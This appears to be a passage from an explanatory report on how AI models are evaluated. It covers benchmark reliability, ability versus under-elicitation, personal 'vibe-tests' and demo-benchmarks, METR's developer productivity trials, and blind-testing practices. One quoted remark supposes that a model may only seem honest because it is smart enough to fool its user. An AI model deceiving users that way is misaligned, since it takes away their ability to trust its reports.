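| Family pass⁴ | Being right every time, across repeated runs and related versions | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Across the 18 models tested, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The model with the widest gap succeeded at least once on nearly every family but every time on fewer than one in five.

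Some of the gap is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent attempts will get all four right only 89% of the time. So the top models' lower scores don't necessarily mean they are unusually erratic.

The benchmark probably makes models look less reliable on easy work than they are. In May and June 2026, its designers gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, four tries at each question and kept only the questions that at least one model got wrong at least once. This would have removed most easy questions.

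Seventy-three percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting objects or reading colours. Extra reasoning helped much less on these than on text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues also gave the models no tools, because they wanted to measure the models alone. An ordinary product might let the model enlarge part of the picture, as the zoom tool did in Pokémon.

A tester could therefore check whether these failures come from under-elicitation by repeating the failed prompts with a zoom tool, running each one several times and taking the most common answer. Voting will remove most of the model's errors if they are independent, but it won't help when the model misreads a picture the same way on every run. The tester would then have to count successes on new pictures of the same kind.

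### Lack of ability or lack of elicitation

For research, the two explanations are harder to separate. Some of the CRUX evidence suggests under-elicitation. In the trial runs without reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote far worse papers, so one setting had already made a large difference. The agents also left money unspent and forgot rules that software could have enforced. Kirgis and colleagues tried to require 48 hours of exploration before any writing, but they let a helper agent waive the rule if it thought the exploration was sufficient.

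However, the agents had most of what they seemed to need. Their reviewers had told them what was wrong, they had days left, and they could have started again with a fresh helper. Even when the scaffold in Codex stopped the agent from finishing early, the paper was still poor. Money and time were apparently not the main obstacle, although the lack of better instructions might have been.

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving agents more help in steps. Suppose researchers collect the central questions of 20 unpublished papers and run the same model on each of them under four conditions:

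1. The agent works alone, as in the CRUX experiment.
2. The scaffold enforces good habits but contains no ideas about the subject. It blocks writing until the exploration time is over, and it starts a fresh agent without the old notes after two rejections in a row.
3. The agent has the same scaffold, and an expert also marks the most serious criticism of each draft without saying how to answer it.
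4. The expert also suggests an approach.

If the papers became good enough in the second condition, the model already had the ability, but the original setup didn't bring it out. If they improved only in the third, the model could fix serious faults but couldn't tell which faults were serious. If they became good enough only in the fourth, the model lacked the ideas. A scaffold could make up for the first problem with little effort, but the other two would need an expert or a better model.

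The researchers would have to develop the scaffold on other papers, for the same reason that AISI separates tuning tasks from evaluation tasks. They should also let the agent report that it has found nothing worth publishing. The graders could be specialists who didn't write the original papers, and they should receive the agents' papers mixed with human ones in the same format. Including good human papers would let the researchers check whether the graders and the AI reviewer accept anything.

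With 20 papers in each condition, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 10% to 50%. At $3,000 a run, the 80 runs would cost $240,000, not including the chips or the graders' time. Detecting a smaller rise would require many more papers, and finding specialists willing to read them closely may be harder than finding the money.

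## How far to trust personal tests and first impressions

Few people can pay for 80 research runs and a panel of specialists to evaluate a new model. Most give it some tasks of their own and judge the answers themselves, which many of them call "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical people who use AI daily. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The survey doesn't show whether the feeling or the score was wrong in those cases.

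### Personal tests and public demonstrations

Ethan Mollick repeats a set of creative and analytical exercises with each new model release. *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, describes asking image models for an otter on a plane, and language models for a paragraph about someone who has only 47 words left to speak. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the words. Mollick also had several models rate a plan to deliver guacamole by drone, ten times each. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but Grok's were enthusiastic while GPT-5's were sceptical. A company that wants advice on business plans would need to know about this difference, which few benchmarks measure.

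For *My benchmark for large language models*, Carlini (2024) turned requests from his own conversations with models into nearly 100 automatic tests. In one test, a model must write a C program that draws an American flag. The software runs the program and then uses a second model to identify the flag in the picture. Carlini used no special prompts because he wanted to know what he would get by simply typing his question. He also published the tests, so later models may have trained on them.

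Other people keep tasks that AI models have failed and try them again on new models. For years, one of Mollick's was to make a map showing how far someone can travel from a city in a given time, which no earlier model had done even halfway well. According to One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Claude Fable 5 worked on it for hours, had other agents look up more than 2,200 flights, and delivered a working map.

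The most famous tests are public demonstrations, such as rebuilding the game Minecraft from one prompt. Simon Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a code for images. Anyone can see within seconds whether the bicycle has pedals. kuber.studio calls such tasks "demo-benchmarks" and argues that companies can easily prepare for a fixed, famous test before the next release.

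Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that companies doing this would get caught as soon as someone tried other animals and vehicles. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested this with 1,008 drawings covering eight animals, six vehicles and seven models. An AI judge ranked the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. After adjusting for difficulty, Castillo found no company whose models drew that combination better than chance could explain. The experiment would have missed a boost of less than about 0.6 points on the judge's five-point scale. It also couldn't detect training on SVG drawing in general, which Google does openly.

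A demonstration can stop indicating how useful a model is even if nobody trains for it. Until April 2026, the models that drew better pelicans were mostly the more useful ones. Then Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* that a version of Qwen3.6 small enough for a laptop had beaten Claude Opus 4.7. Willison also preferred Qwen's drawing on a secret backup test, a flamingo on a unicycle, but very much doubted that the laptop model was more useful.

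### What daily use can reveal

A personal test can fit the user's work far better than a benchmark, and this can change which model wins. Itzhak and colleagues had an AI system rewrite programming problems for different kinds of user, and had AI judges compare the answers from each user's point of view. Judging for a beginner, they preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-4o 9% of the time on the original problems and 94% of the time on the personalised ones. When the problems were reworded but not personalised, the figure was 8%. However, the users were simulated, and real beginners might not share the judges' preferences.

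Longer use may also reveal a change that benchmark scores don't show. Soon after Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, Alderson wrote in *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?* that it had at first seemed no different from Sonnet 4.5. With more use, Alderson found that Opus could work for an hour or more without going badly wrong. Alderson thinks that chatting with a model no longer shows how good it is, and that benchmarks don't measure how often someone has to step in.

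Willison also saw no clear difference during two days with Opus 4.5. By January, Willison (2026) was writing that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up much harder programming problems. The programmer Martin Fowler came to the same view in May. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) quotes Willison. Fowler also gives Claude Code part of the credit for the improvement.

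The scores had partly reflected the change. METR had estimated a longer time horizon for Opus 4.5 than for GPT-5, but the confidence intervals overlapped so much that nobody could have predicted a turning point from the estimates.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a customer story about Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin. Its head of research, Silas Alberti, says the company trusts its engineers over any score, because models have often done well on a benchmark and then failed in use. On the hardest part of Cognition's own benchmark, the previous Opus model scored about 10% and Fable 5 scored about 30%, and the team first suspected a bug. Cognition's engineers usually argue for weeks over whether a higher score reflects a better model, but this time what they saw in their daily work matched the score.

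The story appears on the website of the company that sells the model. It includes no figures for the daily work and no mention of hiding from the engineers which model they were using. The improvement had already shown up in the benchmark, so Cognition's experience supports checking scores against use more than ignoring them.

### Why impressions mislead

GPT-5 made a poor first impression in August 2025, but three months later Goedecke preferred a version of it for coding (*Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*). Many early users may not have seen GPT-5 at its best. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's complaint that asking "GPT-5" a question sometimes got you the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst.

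Goedecke also doubts that people can judge a model that is better than they are. A weak chess player loses to both a program from the early 1980s and a modern one, so the player can't tell from those games which program is better. The player could find out by having the programs play each other, but much of what people ask models to do can't be tested that way. Fable 5 once worked for nine and a half hours on research software for Mollick, who had spent only an hour with the results when he wrote about it. AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* raises a similar doubt about the model's apparent honesty: "maybe it's just that it's smart enough to make me think that".

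People may also mistake a pleasant style for ability. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), people tended to prefer GPT-3.5's replies to those of the newer GPT-4o, probably because GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging. Seeing good answers to some questions can also mislead people about how a model will do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) shows that a model can be better than another on every question and still cause more errors, if its good answers lead people to use it for questions it gets wrong.

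Expectations can affect how people judge an AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who expected a system to adapt to them believed afterwards that it had improved their performance, but the system's description had no direct effect on their results. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues told people that an AI would either help or hinder them in a letter-recognition task, though there was no AI. People expected to do well whichever they were told, so deciding to be sceptical may not be enough to counter this bias.

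### METR's developer trial

The best-known evidence that experienced people misjudge AI is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, the programmers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

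| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that took an hour without AI would therefore take about 71 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it took 48. The times they had logged themselves contradicted this impression. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply elsewhere. The projects had high standards and averaged over a million lines of code, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before.

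### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger than measured, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI would help most. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks, and one described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Programmers often did other work while an agent was running, which made the timing unreliable. METR is now redesigning the study. METR's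 *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed programmers up, but the trial gives only very weak evidence of how much.

The follow-up therefore showed that the slowdown no longer described current tools, but not that people had become better at estimating the effect. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

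The METR (2025) trial shows that experts working in their own field can be wrong about whether a tool helps at all. But it measured speed, so it is only indirect evidence about how well people judge a model's ability. A model may write correct code and still slow down a programmer who has to explain the task, wait and check the result. METR worried that readers would take the slowdown as proof that AI wasn't capable, even though it had recently found that models could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The programmers also had to imagine how long each task would have taken without AI, whereas someone comparing two models can look at both answers and will still choose the better model if they overrate both by the same amount.

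### Practices that reduce error

Suppose a museum curator wants to know whether a new model turns her notes into better catalogue entries than the old one does. Before trying it, she writes down a prediction, for example that she will prefer the new model's entry for at least eight of ten objects and find no wrong dates. Without a written prediction, she might see six good entries and decide that six was what she had hoped for.

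She then has a colleague remove the models' names and put the two entries for each object in random order. If the models were equally good, she would still prefer the new one for six or more objects 38% of the time, but for eight or more only about 5% of the time. Frequent users can often recognise a model's style, so she should also guess which model wrote each entry. If she is nearly always right, hiding the names achieved little. The names should also be hidden from an AI judge. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), models rated texts 8 to 10 percentage points more informative when a false label named the judging model as the author.

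The curator should use notes that have never been online, keep the prompts and answers to herself, and choose a service that doesn't train on what she types. Willison's flamingo test stopped being private when he published it. *Ask HN* (2025), a discussion thread, invited people to share prompts that no model could answer. One commenter begged people not to share theirs, and another said that the old prompts no longer stumped models and that finding a new one took time.

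Finally, the curator runs the old model again with the same notes, prompt, tools and effort setting, since her memory of its work may come from an older version of the software around it. If the old model now writes entries as good as the new one's, the improvement she noticed probably came from the software or from her own notes. For One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future*, Mollick used the same prompt to ask several models, from OpenAI's year-old o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro, for a simulation of a harbour town over about 6,000 years. Only GPT-5.5 Pro made a town that evolved, while the others just replaced its buildings. Mollick published all the results so readers could compare them.
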